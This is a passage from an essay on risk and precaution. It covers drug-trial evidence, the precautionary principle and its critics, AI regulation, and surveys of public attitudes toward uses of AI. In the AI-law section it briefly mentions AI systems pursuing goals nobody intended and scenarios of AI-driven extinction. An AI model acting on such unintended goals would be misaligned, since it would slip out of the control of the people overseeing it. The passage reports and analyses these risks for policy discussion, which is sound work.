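Djulbegovic and colleagues think the near-even split follows from the ethics of trials. Doctors should assign patients to treatments at random only when they are unsure which is better. If they already expected a new drug to do better 80% of the time, many patients would refuse to risk getting the old one. Investigators also tend to test treatments they have high hopes for, which may explain the slight advantage for new ones. The result applies to treatments promising enough to reach a large trial but not so promising that a trial would be unethical. It is weak evidence about a random new compound or a remedy sold without testing.

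A small average advantage may also not outweigh side effects and inconvenience. Most of the data came from American cancer trials. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Dent and Raftery, 2011) reports that 24% of those trials found a statistically significant advantage for the new treatment. HealthDay reports that researchers who weighed risks against benefits preferred the new treatment in 41% of comparisons, and that 15% of the trials led to breakthroughs.

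The review is limited mainly because it covered less than 1% of the available trials and included only publicly funded ones. Drug companies pay for many of the trials that lead to approval, and they may compare their drugs with weak alternatives or leave failed trials unpublished.

In a 2004 legal settlement, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to post the results of all its trials, published or not. *Treatment Success in Cancer* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) used these results to compare 40 of the company's cancer trials with 77 by a publicly funded Canadian group. New treatments had a much larger advantage in the company's trials, with a ratio of 0.61 compared with 0.86. But about three quarters of the company's comparisons were of anti-nausea drugs, for which new treatments did about equally well in both sets of trials. For survival, the ratio was 0.91 in both. The larger advantage in the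 company's trials may therefore come mostly from what it chose to test.

The 2013 comparison also counted deaths caused by treatment, which bear more directly on harm. The ratio of these deaths with new treatments to those with standard ones was 1.03 in the company's trials and 1.39 in the Canadian ones. Neither ratio differs reliably from 1, and the Canadian one is compatible with anything from about half as many deaths with new treatments to more than three times as many.

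### The same drug for two patients

A new drug can do slightly better than an old one on average and still have more undiscovered harms. The survival figures in these trials already include deaths from side effects during follow-up, but they leave out later deaths and harms to kinds of patients the trials excluded. A very rare side effect also barely changes an average. Suppose a new drug cuts yearly deaths from 200 to 190 in every 10,000 patients, but causes 1 more death in 10,000 through liver failure that no trial was large enough to detect. It still saves 9 lives in 10,000, but if a million people take it, 100 of them will die from a side effect they were not warned about.

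Whether to accept that uncertainty depends on what else a patient could take. In another invented example, a disease kills 100 of every 10,000 untreated patients each year. An old drug with a long record prevents 60 of these deaths, and trials suggest that a new drug would prevent 63. But the new drug has a 10% chance of a hidden side effect that would kill 40 in 10,000 patients a year. That is an expected loss of 4 lives, so the new drug would prevent an expected 59 deaths, one fewer than the old drug.

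| Expected deaths prevented per 10,000 patients a year | Patient who does well on the old drug | Patient who can't take the old drug |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new drug | 60 | 0 |
| With the new drug | 59 | 59 |
| Gain from taking the new drug | −1 | +59 |

The first patient should stay on the old drug, and the second should take the new one. Even if the side effect were certain, the second patient would be better off with the new drug because it would prevent 63 deaths and cause 40.

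Now suppose that several years of wide use reveal no new harm, and the chance of a hidden side effect falls to 2%. The expected loss is then 0.8 lives, so the new drug prevents 62.2 deaths on balance, and the first patient should switch. Switching becomes the better choice for this patient once the chance falls below 7.5%. The first patient would have lost very little by waiting, but the second would have gone without most of the available protection for years.

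This is why Public Citizen's exception for breakthroughs makes sense, but it is hard to apply. The drugs that patients with no alternative most want often have the least evidence behind them. Mooghali and colleagues studied 52 cancer drugs, 36 of which the FDA had designated as breakthrough therapies. Eleven of the 52 later lost approval for their original use. The benefit of such a drug may be as uncertain as its harm, so a patient with no other treatment could suffer the side effects and gain nothing.

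### Drugs that look safe because nobody has studied them

The number of warnings depends on how hard people have looked for harm as well as how much harm there is. In the study by Doernberg and colleagues, drugs for rare diseases went much longer before their first safety action than other drugs did. Drugs for rare diseases may be safer, but the researchers point out that problems are hard to detect when few people take a drug. Safety actions came sooner for drugs whose makers had to carry out further studies after approval.

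Mooghali and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of the 13 cancer drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the 39 whose studies did not. The extra analyses may have uncovered harms that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But the FDA may also have asked for them when it already suspected a problem, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from looking harder. New warnings were also more common for drugs that later received full approval than for those that lost approval. A successful drug stays in use and under study, so regulators have more chances to add warnings.

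How long a drug has been on sale also affects how many warnings it has. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* found that these drugs gained new boxed warnings at a rate of 3.4% a year, and that those on the market longer had accumulated more. Counting warnings alone would therefore make older antibodies look more dangerous, even though their risks are better known. Comparisons of AI medical device recalls also need to account for how long and how widely hospitals have used each device.

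A drug's label can lack a warning for reasons unrelated to the drug's safety. Lasser and colleagues compared the labels of several beta-blockers, a family of heart drugs. Suddenly stopping a beta-blocker can worsen coronary heart disease. Timolol's label had a boxed warning about this by 1983, metoprolol's by 1985 and atenolol's by 1987, but three similar drugs still had none when the study ended. Doctors report fewer than 10% of adverse reactions to the FDA, so many harms never enter its records.

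These problems make it risky to treat an old drug as safe merely because it has no recent warnings. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2013) explains that American manufacturers have had to prove a drug safe before selling it only since 1938, and to prove that it works only since 1962. Some remedies from before those dates are still in use, and their long record comes mostly from ordinary practice, where a doctor may mistake a side effect for part of the illness. More than half of the 101 changes that Insani and colleagues counted concerned drugs over 15 years old.

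Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and parents gave it to feverish children for about eighty years before studies linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal disease of the brain and liver. The syndrome usually follows a viral infection such as flu or chickenpox, so anyone who saw a child fall ill after taking aspirin could easily have blamed the virus.

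## What reviews of past precaution found

Doctors took about eighty years to connect aspirin with Reye's syndrome. Governments often have to decide what to do about a suspected danger long before anyone can prove it. The precautionary principle is supposed to guide them, but its weak and strong forms lead to very different decisions.

The weak form of the precautionary principle, as in the Rio Declaration (1992), only stops governments from using uncertainty as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". The UN General Assembly adopted a strong form in the *World Charter for Nature* (1982) for activities that might damage nature: "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed." Under the strong form, uncertainty about whether a new pesticide would harm nature is enough to stop its use.

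### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a strong form for one kind of danger. They call it ruin, meaning a loss that spreads through a whole system and can never be reversed, such as human extinction. Where ruin is possible, they want near-certainty of safety before anyone goes ahead. Their argument has four steps:

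1. Ruin ends the game. A gambler who loses half a fortune can win it back, but one who loses everything cannot play again.
2. A small chance of ruin grows with repetition. If each exposure brings ruin with probability *p*, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks towards zero. When *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000.
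3. If it is reasonable to take such a risk once, it is reasonable to take it again. Accepting each small risk on its own merits therefore leads to almost certain ruin.
4. Losing the entire future is an infinite loss. Even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit, so weighing costs against benefits cannot justify the risk.

The arithmetic in step 2 is right, but it assumes a separate risk each time. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new kind of crop has a fatal flaw, which some harvest will eventually trigger. However many harvests there are, the chance of ruin never exceeds 1%. That may still be far too high, but it doesn't make ruin certain. The argument works better for a long series of different inventions. A civilisation that accepts an independent 1% chance of ruin from each invention has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred of them.

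Step 4 also applies to banning GM crops, which has some tiny chance of ending in ruin too, for example if a plant disease spread that only genetic engineering could stop in time. If both options have an infinite expected loss, the argument gives no reason to prefer either. The obvious fix is to choose whichever option is less likely to end in ruin, but that requires the probability estimates that Taleb and colleagues hoped to avoid.

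They try to avoid the problem by looking at how far harm could spread. They would allow nuclear power on a small scale, because an accident does mostly local damage, but would severely limit GM crops, which can breed with wild plants and are sown across whole continents. This leads them to defend trusting nature, though they do not think it is kind. They argue that life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, and that natural selection and traditional breeding usually stop a harmful variation before it spreads far.

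This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because people could only have evolved on a planet where life survived. They would see an unbroken record even if life had been wiped out on most planets where it began. Planting one variety over a huge area is also common with conventional crops. Taleb and colleagues themselves illustrate the danger with the nineteenth-century potato famine, which struck conventional potatoes.

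The absence of a catastrophe from GM crops so far proves little. Farmers have grown them widely for about thirty years, and if each year counts as one trial, the rule of three shows that this record can't rule out an annual risk of 10%. The better reason to doubt that GM crops could end civilisation is that nobody has described a plausible way they could.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Approving a drug might poison patients, and refusing it might leave them to die of their disease, so a regulator who must avoid any possible serious harm can do neither. In Sunstein's view, people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks, partly from a mistaken belief that nature is benign.

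Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein confuses local harm with ruin. Crossing a road risks one person's life, so a rule against risking everyone's life would still allow it. This answers the charge that precaution would stop all activity, but it does not help when each option might contribute to a global disaster, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal, which warms the climate. Taleb and colleagues advise removing the source of a danger rather than adding a remedy, but the country still has to choose which source to remove.

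Sunstein accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he considers hazards whose possible outcomes we can list but whose probabilities we can't estimate. One response is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with two gambles. The first pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is clearly better.

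Gardiner, following John Rawls, recommends maximin only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains given up, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. The threat must also be realistic. Sunstein suggests that such reasoning could support a "Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle", but warns of serious problems if avoiding the worst case is very costly, gives up large benefits or creates uncertain risks of its own.

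The narrower rule does not lead to paralysis, but it settles few disputes because people usually care a great deal about the benefits of a technology they are arguing over. It also still requires some judgment of probability, since calling a threat "realistic" is a rough estimate of how likely it is.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) shows how to make that judgment explicit by giving a weight to all unforeseen possibilities. Suppose a new product is 10 units of welfare better than a familiar one across all foreseen possibilities, but would be at least 200 units worse if something unforeseen happened. With a weight of 0.1 on the unforeseen, choosing the familiar product avoids a weighted loss of 20 units and gives up only 10. With a weight of 0.02, it avoids a weighted loss of only 4. Precaution is right if surprises are common enough and bad enough, and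 past warnings are one source of evidence on whether they are.

### Warnings that people ignored

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two collections of such cases. The first, from 2001, covered 14 hazards, including benzene, PCBs, mad cow disease and the collapse of fish stocks (listed in Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings*). The second added 20 case studies.

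Asbestos is probably the clearest example. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned in 1898 about the effects of asbestos dust. Britain did not ban the last type in commercial use until 1999, and more than 2,000 people a year there still die of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos that usually takes decades to appear.

These histories show that ignoring a good warning can be disastrous, but they can't be used to estimate how often warnings are good, because the editors were looking for hazards that turned out to be real. They also offer little support for judging risk by naturalness or novelty, since asbestos is a natural mineral and fishing is an ancient trade. Deane was worried about the dust's effects on workers, which are much better evidence of danger than a product's newness.

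### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. Hansen and Tickner searched more thoroughly for their chapter in the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 alleged false alarms, mostly from a few critics of regulation, and accepted one as genuine only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the risk was not real.

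| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics overlooked other risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms make up less than 5% of the list, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". Their own figures don't support so strong a conclusion. Leaving aside the 24 cases in the other three categories, 28 alarms were real, 4 were false and 32 are undecided. The share of false alarms among these 64 could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 56%, depending on how the undecided cases turn out. Mobile phones are one of the undecided cases, and a 2024 review commissioned by the World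 Health Organization found that they probably do not cause brain cancer.

Some of the verdicts are also debatable. Hansen and Tickner classify monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although controlled trials have not consistently found that people react to the amounts in ordinary food. Even a real risk can be regulated too heavily, so the 28 cases are not all successes for precaution.

The list includes only cases in which regulators acted, so it excludes some harmful scares. Health agencies kept recommending the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, but vaccination rates fell in Britain because parents were frightened. The list also excludes useful products that companies abandoned because they expected trouble from regulators, since products that never existed can't be used as case studies.

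Selection also biases the list in the other direction, because critics of regulation chose cases they thought were false alarms. The list should therefore contain more false alarms than a random sample of warnings would. So many of their examples turned out to be real risks that there is good reason to distrust such lists, but we can't use these cases to estimate how often warnings in general are false.

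Two of the four false alarms were about artificial things, the sweetener saccharin and food irradiation. The other two were about natural diseases. One was southern corn leaf blight, a fungus that American officials expected to destroy much of the maize crop again in 1971. They had farmers plant extra maize, but the fungus did far less damage than they feared.

The swine flu case was the most harmful of the four. In January 1976, a new strain infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and the US government decided to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread, but officials thought that distributing it would then take too long. The epidemic never came, and about 40 million people had been vaccinated by the time the programme stopped in December. The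 vaccine was linked to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves, which affected roughly 1 in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated and fewer than 1 in a million other people.

The decision was defensible, since a pandemic could have killed far more people than the vaccine did. But it supports Sunstein's point that a precaution can have dangers of its own, because the precaution was a new vaccine given to millions of people at once.

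### Reactors after Fukushima

Hansen and Tickner hardly discuss deaths from precautions against nuclear power, which later researchers have tried to count. After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan gradually stopped its other reactors. Power companies burned more fossil fuel and raised their prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that people responded by using less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. They compared this with 1,232 deaths from the accident and concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident.

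That comparison is misleading, because almost all of the 1,232 deaths came from the evacuation, not radiation. Many were old or ill people whom officials had moved out of hospitals and nursing homes. The evacuation was also a precaution, so the study mostly compares deaths from one precaution with deaths from another.

The possible benefit of the shutdown was to prevent another accident like Fukushima. By 2011, Japan's reactors had run for about 1,500 reactor-years, with one accident on that scale. At that rate, running 50 reactors for four more years would have had about a 13% chance of causing another. If a second accident and evacuation killed 2,300 people, roughly the number of deaths now attributed to the first evacuation and its aftermath, the expected number of deaths would be about 300. This crude estimate ignores the displacement of more than 150,000 people, but it suggests that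 the shutdown caused more deaths than it prevented.

Higher prices may not be the main reason people used less electricity. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka (2023) found that government campaigns to save energy also increased deaths, especially on very hot days, when people used less air conditioning. If the campaigns caused some of the deaths, Japan could have avoided those deaths without restarting a reactor. When Neidell and colleagues published their study in a journal in 2021, the title and abstract no longer mentioned the precautionary principle or compared the shutdown with the accident.

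Precaution can cause harm by increasing air pollution. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear phase-out was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal plants replaced some of the lost power.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its inventors announced it in 2000 as a way to reduce vitamin A deficiency, which blinds and kills children in poor countries. In 2014, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade because of delays in approving it.

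Their figure assumes that the rice could have been ready by 2002, which is doubtful. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the main obstacle was disappointing harvests in field trials, not activists or regulation. Precaution caused only part of the delay, and nobody has reliably estimated how much.

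The cause of the later delay in the Philippines is easier to identify. The government's rice research institute, PhilRice, applied to run field trials in February 2017 and received a permit for commercial growing in July 2021. In April 2024, the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit and stopped commercial growing until government agencies could prove the rice safe. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

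Genetic Literacy Project's *Philippines court bungled its interpretation of the precautionary principle* (2024) criticises the ruling for misusing the Rio Declaration. The criticism is partly justified, since Rio allows governments to act without proof of danger but doesn't require anyone to prove safety. However, Philippine courts' own rules give the right to a healthy environment the benefit of the doubt. HRonlinePH (2024) reports that SEARICE, a group that campaigned against the rice, argued that the rice's benefits were not worth the possible harm to farmers and the environment.

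On the other side, scientists quoted in *Thousands of children could die after court backs campaign group* warned that the ruling could lead to tens of thousands of deaths. That seems too high for the Philippines alone. A 2015 study in *The Lancet Global Health* attributed about 106,000 child deaths in 2013 to vitamin A deficiency, over 95% of them in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. The Philippine Court of Appeals noted that the rice was meant to supply only part of the vitamin A people need, alongside existing programmes. The ruling could still do great harm if it discouraged countries where the deficiency kills more children from growing the rice.

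Even a modest number of preventable deaths matters a great deal here, because the known risks of golden rice are so small. GM food has a good safety record, and most people already eat beta-carotene in carrots and leafy vegetables. Taleb and colleagues object that unknown risks remain and that vitamin programmes offer an alternative. But those programmes miss some children, and the objection depends on Taleb and colleagues' weak argument that GM crops could cause ruin.

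### Panics over new media

Some alarms recur with each new technology. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Amy Orben (2020) recalls a 1941 study that described more than half of the children it examined as severely addicted to radio crime dramas. People later had similar fears about comic books, television, video games and social media.

Orben describes a four-stage cycle. People become worried about a new technology that children are using. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. Before they reach useful conclusions, another technology arrives and the worry shifts to it.

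The history is a good reason to give little weight to alarm alone. If people raise the alarm about every new medium, harmful or not, the alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it neither raises nor lowers the odds of harm. Someone who dismisses a new alarm because the old ones were wrong is relying on the base rate of harm among earlier media, which may be low.

That base rate is uncertain. If eight alarms in a row had been false, the true share of justified alarms could still be as high as 31%. We also can't be sure that all eight were false, because on Orben's account researchers often moved on before settling the question. The list is biased too, since people call an alarm a panic only when they think it was mistaken, which is why nobody includes the doctors who warned about cigarettes. And the record applies only to similar technologies, so radio dramas are a poor comparison for a machine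 that can write software or operate a laboratory.

Sunstein recounts John Maynard Keynes's warning that people facing an unknowable future tend to assume it will resemble the present. For example, they might reason that AI will not cause a catastrophe because earlier inventions did not.

### Precaution in AI law

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, law professor Tokson (2024) argues that legislators should take precautions without waiting for exact probabilities when many experts see a serious chance of catastrophe. Tokson recommends maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case. The newsletter *AI Snake Oil* had argued that estimates of extinction risk are baseless because nothing comparable has ever happened. Tokson replies that parts of the scenario have precedents: machines already outperform people at some tasks, AI systems sometimes pursue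 goals that nobody intended, and humans have driven less capable species extinct. One can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the estimates.

This gives the estimates some basis but doesn't show that they are precise. If each of three estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27. Tokson's argument doesn't depend on maximin, which is meant for cases where nobody can estimate probabilities. If the chance of extinction is anywhere near 10%, ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies a great deal of caution.

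AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that risk-management rules derived from the precautionary principle were designed for an older kind of AI and are poorly suited to large language models, so governments should regulate particular applications instead. Regulating applications makes sense for harms that depend on the setting, such as bad medical advice. It is less convincing for dangers that come from a model's general abilities, because a model that could help someone make a weapon is dangerous whichever application it was sold for.

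How much precaution is justified depends on the measure's drawbacks and whether it would work. Requiring companies to report accidents has only minor drawbacks, even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. A ban on AI much more capable than humans would have far greater ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a ban, possibly for decades, and acknowledges that it would mean giving up useful abilities and would create some risk of authoritarian control.

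Critics quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) say that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The worst outcome could also still happen if one country banned the work and others carried on, so even maximin would give little reason for a ban. In the paper's model, a moratorium can be in a country's interest, but countries still lack good ways to check each other's compliance.

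Some arguments for precaution on AI reach conclusions that their version of the principle doesn't support. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) concludes that developers should have to show that the risks of human-level AI are manageable. But the wording it cites as the principle's "strongest formulation" is close to the Rio Declaration's, which doesn't shift the burden of proof. The conclusion needs wording that does, more like that of the World Charter for Nature.

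Legislators have mostly chosen weaker measures. Tokson supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), accepts that governments must often make policy before the evidence is complete. A narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

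State AI laws may not last. In March 2026, the Trump administration called for overriding them, according to The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026). *Regulating AI* (2026) examined policy reports by state committees and found that the committees hardly ever considered going further by slowing or refusing the technology.

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and requires makers of high-risk systems to assess and control the dangers before selling those systems. Eguiluz and Laukyte (2025) praise the Act in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* for acting early while leaving room for innovation. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Many of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November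 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to sixteen months.

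## Surveys of how the public judges AI

Every AI system is artificial, so artificiality alone can't explain why people accept some uses of AI and reject others. But people call some uses much more unnatural than others. Surveys can test whether they mean that those uses are dangerous, and whether people worry most about the newest dangers.

### Unnatural uses and risky uses

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. The sample matched the US population in sex, age and politics. The uses ranged from drafting office emails to launching nuclear bombs, and 20 of them were ways of treating an AI system, such as thanking it or lying to it. Each person judged 12 uses, so about 70 people judged each use. They first marked whether the use was risky, created benefit, was dishonest, was unnatural, or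 reduced accountability, and then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7.

The researchers chose these five qualities from a list of 12 because they had best predicted acceptability in a pilot survey. To test them, they fitted an equation to 99 of the uses, predicted the average acceptability of the remaining one, and repeated this for each use. The predictions explained 91.4% of the variance in average acceptability. Without the other three qualities, risk and benefit explained 69.6%.

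People did not seem to use "unnatural" as another word for "dangerous". Across the 100 uses, the correlation between the share of people who called a use unnatural and the share who called it risky was only 0.18. One therefore explains about 3% of the variance in the other, and a correlation that small could be due to chance.

| Use of AI | Unnatural | Risky | Beneficial | Acceptability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
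| Having a romantic relationship with a robot | 97% | 42% | 11% | 1.89 |
| Leaving an AI version of yourself to talk to people after your death | 92% | 30% | 20% | 2.42 |
| Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs | 62% | 94% | 8% | 1.31 |
| Relying on AI for emotional support in a crisis | 58% | 37% | 62% | 4.25 |
| Letting AI drive a car with no human on board | 28% | 94% | 35% | 3.43 |
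| Relying on AI to manage personal finances | 7% | 79% | 44% | 4.25 |

For uses in people's personal lives, the fitted equation was:

acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risky + 2.72 × beneficial − 1.16 × dishonest − 1.59 × unnatural − 0.11 × less accountable

In the equation, each quality is the share of people who ticked it. The equation predicts a rating of 1.91 for the romance with a robot, and the actual rating was 1.89. If nobody had called the romance unnatural and the other answers had stayed the same, the predicted rating would be 3.45. If instead nobody had called it risky, the prediction would be only 2.34. For the driverless car, by contrast, riskiness lowers the predicted rating about twice as much as unnaturalness does.

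People seem to make little use of unnaturalness as a cue to danger when they judge AI, but they do often reject a use for being unnatural, whether or not they think it is risky. Complaints about unnaturalness are therefore a poor guide to how dangerous people think a use of AI is. A regulator who treated them as warnings of danger would worry more about robot lovers than about AI managing people's savings, although nearly twice as many people called the latter risky.

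Unnaturalness had a much stronger link with benefit, at −0.62. People may see little point in something that strikes them as unnatural, or they may call a thing unnatural when they see no good reason for it. Someone who thought a robot could relieve grief or loneliness might find the robot less strange.

These correlations compare averages for different uses, so they don't show how one person's opinions are related. The people who find driverless cars unnatural might also be the ones who find them most dangerous, even if the uses that most people call unnatural are not the ones that most people call risky.

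### Checks for halo effects

A person who dislikes a use of AI might tick every bad quality on the list. This is called a halo effect, and it would make the five qualities look like causes of a judgment when they only repeat it. Eriksson and colleagues made four checks:

- **Correlations among the qualities.** General dislike should make all five rise and fall together, but the average correlation between them, ignoring the sign, was only 0.26.
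- **Differences between settings.** Benefit mattered most for personal uses, and reduced accountability clearly mattered only for uses by organisations. Plain dislike would not produce such a pattern.
- **Agreement between opponents and supporters.** The researchers separated the people who found a use acceptable from those who did not. The two sides broadly agreed about which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69) and which were more unnatural (0.55). They hardly agreed about which were more beneficial (0.20).
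- **Neutral ratings.** The researchers then averaged the two sides' ratings with equal weight, so that a use could not score badly just because more people disliked it. The five qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variance in acceptability.

The last result rules out halo effects as the whole explanation for the findings. Eriksson and colleagues go further and take it as confirmation that halo effects don't explain them. But the predictive power fell by about half, as one would expect if halo effects had supplied much of it. Some of the fall must also come from noise. Hardly anyone accepted letting AI launch nuclear bombs, so the supporters' view of that use comes from a handful of people. The qualities' real predictive power probably lies between the two figures.

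The weak agreement about benefit suggests that people's view of an AI system's benefits depends heavily on whether they already like it. This fits the interviews in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), in which people discussing the ethics of AI tended to stress either its moral benefits or its moral risks and rarely mentioned both.

The 91.4% also applies to average opinion, which is much easier to predict than any one person's. Only 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings came from consistent differences between the uses. The rest came from differences between people and from chance.

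### Dread and the unknown

Psychologists have studied what makes hazards seem risky since the 1970s, using a method called the psychometric paradigm. They ask people to rate many hazards on many characteristics, and then look for characteristics that go together. Paul Slovic summarised the results in *Perception of Risk* (1987), using ratings of 81 hazards on 18 characteristics. Most of the differences between hazards came down to two dimensions:

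- **Dread risk** is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and when the people who bear the danger aren't the ones who benefit.
- **Unknown risk** is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to do harm.

Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity, and bicycles scored low on both. Handguns aroused dread but were well understood. Microwave ovens seemed unfamiliar but aroused little dread.

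In Slovic's data, perceived risk depended much more on dread than on the unknown dimension, which includes newness. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. People noticed that microwave ovens were new but weren't very afraid of them, although the novelty heuristic would suggest that perceived risk rises with newness.

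AI has no single position on these dimensions, because its uses differ so much. Letting AI choose bombing targets has almost every feature of a dread risk, while letting it choose someone's news is more like an unknown risk, since any harm would be gradual and hard to see. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, 97% of people called it risky to let AI decide on launching conventional bombs, but only 16% said the same of using AI to monitor employees' productivity. The features of dread risk easily explain this gap, but newness hardly can, because both are recent uses of the same broad technology.

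The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in 2000 that the two-dimension model was much weaker than it seemed. It explained most of the variation in the average ratings of hazards, but only about a fifth of the variation in individuals' ratings. Newness contributed very little. He found that predictions improved when researchers also asked whether a technology tampered with nature or was immoral.

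This result and the correlation of 0.18 can both be true because they come from different comparisons. Sjöberg mainly compared people who judged the same hazard. A person who thinks that nuclear power tampers with nature is likely to rate it as riskier than a neighbour who doesn't, perhaps because dislike of nuclear power affects both answers. Eriksson and colleagues compared different uses of AI and found that the more unnatural ones didn't seem much riskier on average. Knowing that a person finds something unnatural may therefore help to predict that person's fears, even though the label does little to identify which uses the public as a whole considers dangerous.

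### Moral opposition

People who object to AI for being unnatural may not change their minds when they hear that it is safe. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by the psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, investigates how much of the opposition to AI is moral. The researchers analysed American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that those on AI contained roughly as much moral language as those on genetically modified food and vaccines.

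They then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% of people opposed it. Most of these opponents gave answers typical of a moral conviction: they would oppose the use whatever its consequences, thought a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and thought it was wrong everywhere. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses it covered (art, companionship and legal work). Scott and Rozin found the same attitude among most opponents of genetically modified food.

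Opponents usually gave practical reasons, such as errors or lost jobs, even when their other answers suggested a moral objection. People who condemned one use also tended to condemn the others, so a single underlying attitude fitted the answers best. The researchers conclude that people start with a general moral feeling about AI and then find practical arguments to justify that feeling.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. A single underlying attitude could also be practical. Someone who distrusts AI companies has a reason to object to AI art, AI lawyers and AI companions alike. When asked to imagine proof that one of these is beneficial, that person may reject the premise, just as some people in the drug experiments may have doubted that two medicines were equally safe. It is also easy to say that nothing would change one's mind, and some people who say so will change their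 minds later.

Participants' later behavior is stronger evidence. The researchers invited them back 75 and 573 days later to do a task in which using AI benefited them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moral opposition used AI 42% less. They gave up a benefit, as some of Meier and Lappas's participants did by choosing a less effective natural drug.

If an opponent would object to an AI lawyer whether or not it harmed clients, the objection is no evidence either way about whether the AI lawyer is dangerous (a likelihood ratio of 1). The opponent's practical arguments may still be right. Whether AI lawyers invent court cases, for example, doesn't depend on the motives of the person who claims they do.

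Introducing Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Michael Inzlicht, who worked on the research, stresses that moral opponents of AI are a minority despite the attention they receive.

People's moral judgments about AI also do not always depend on who would seem to be the victim. Eriksson and colleagues found that people strongly disapproved of a company deceiving an AI about its intended use (2.44 out of 7), but mostly accepted shutting down an AI that claimed to be conscious and asked to go on existing (5.24). They first called this a paradox, but in the 2026 journal version they argue that it is consistent because people are judging the human behaviour. On this account, people see deception and coercion as wrong in themselves, and shutting a machine down as a legitimate use of control.

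### Experts and the public

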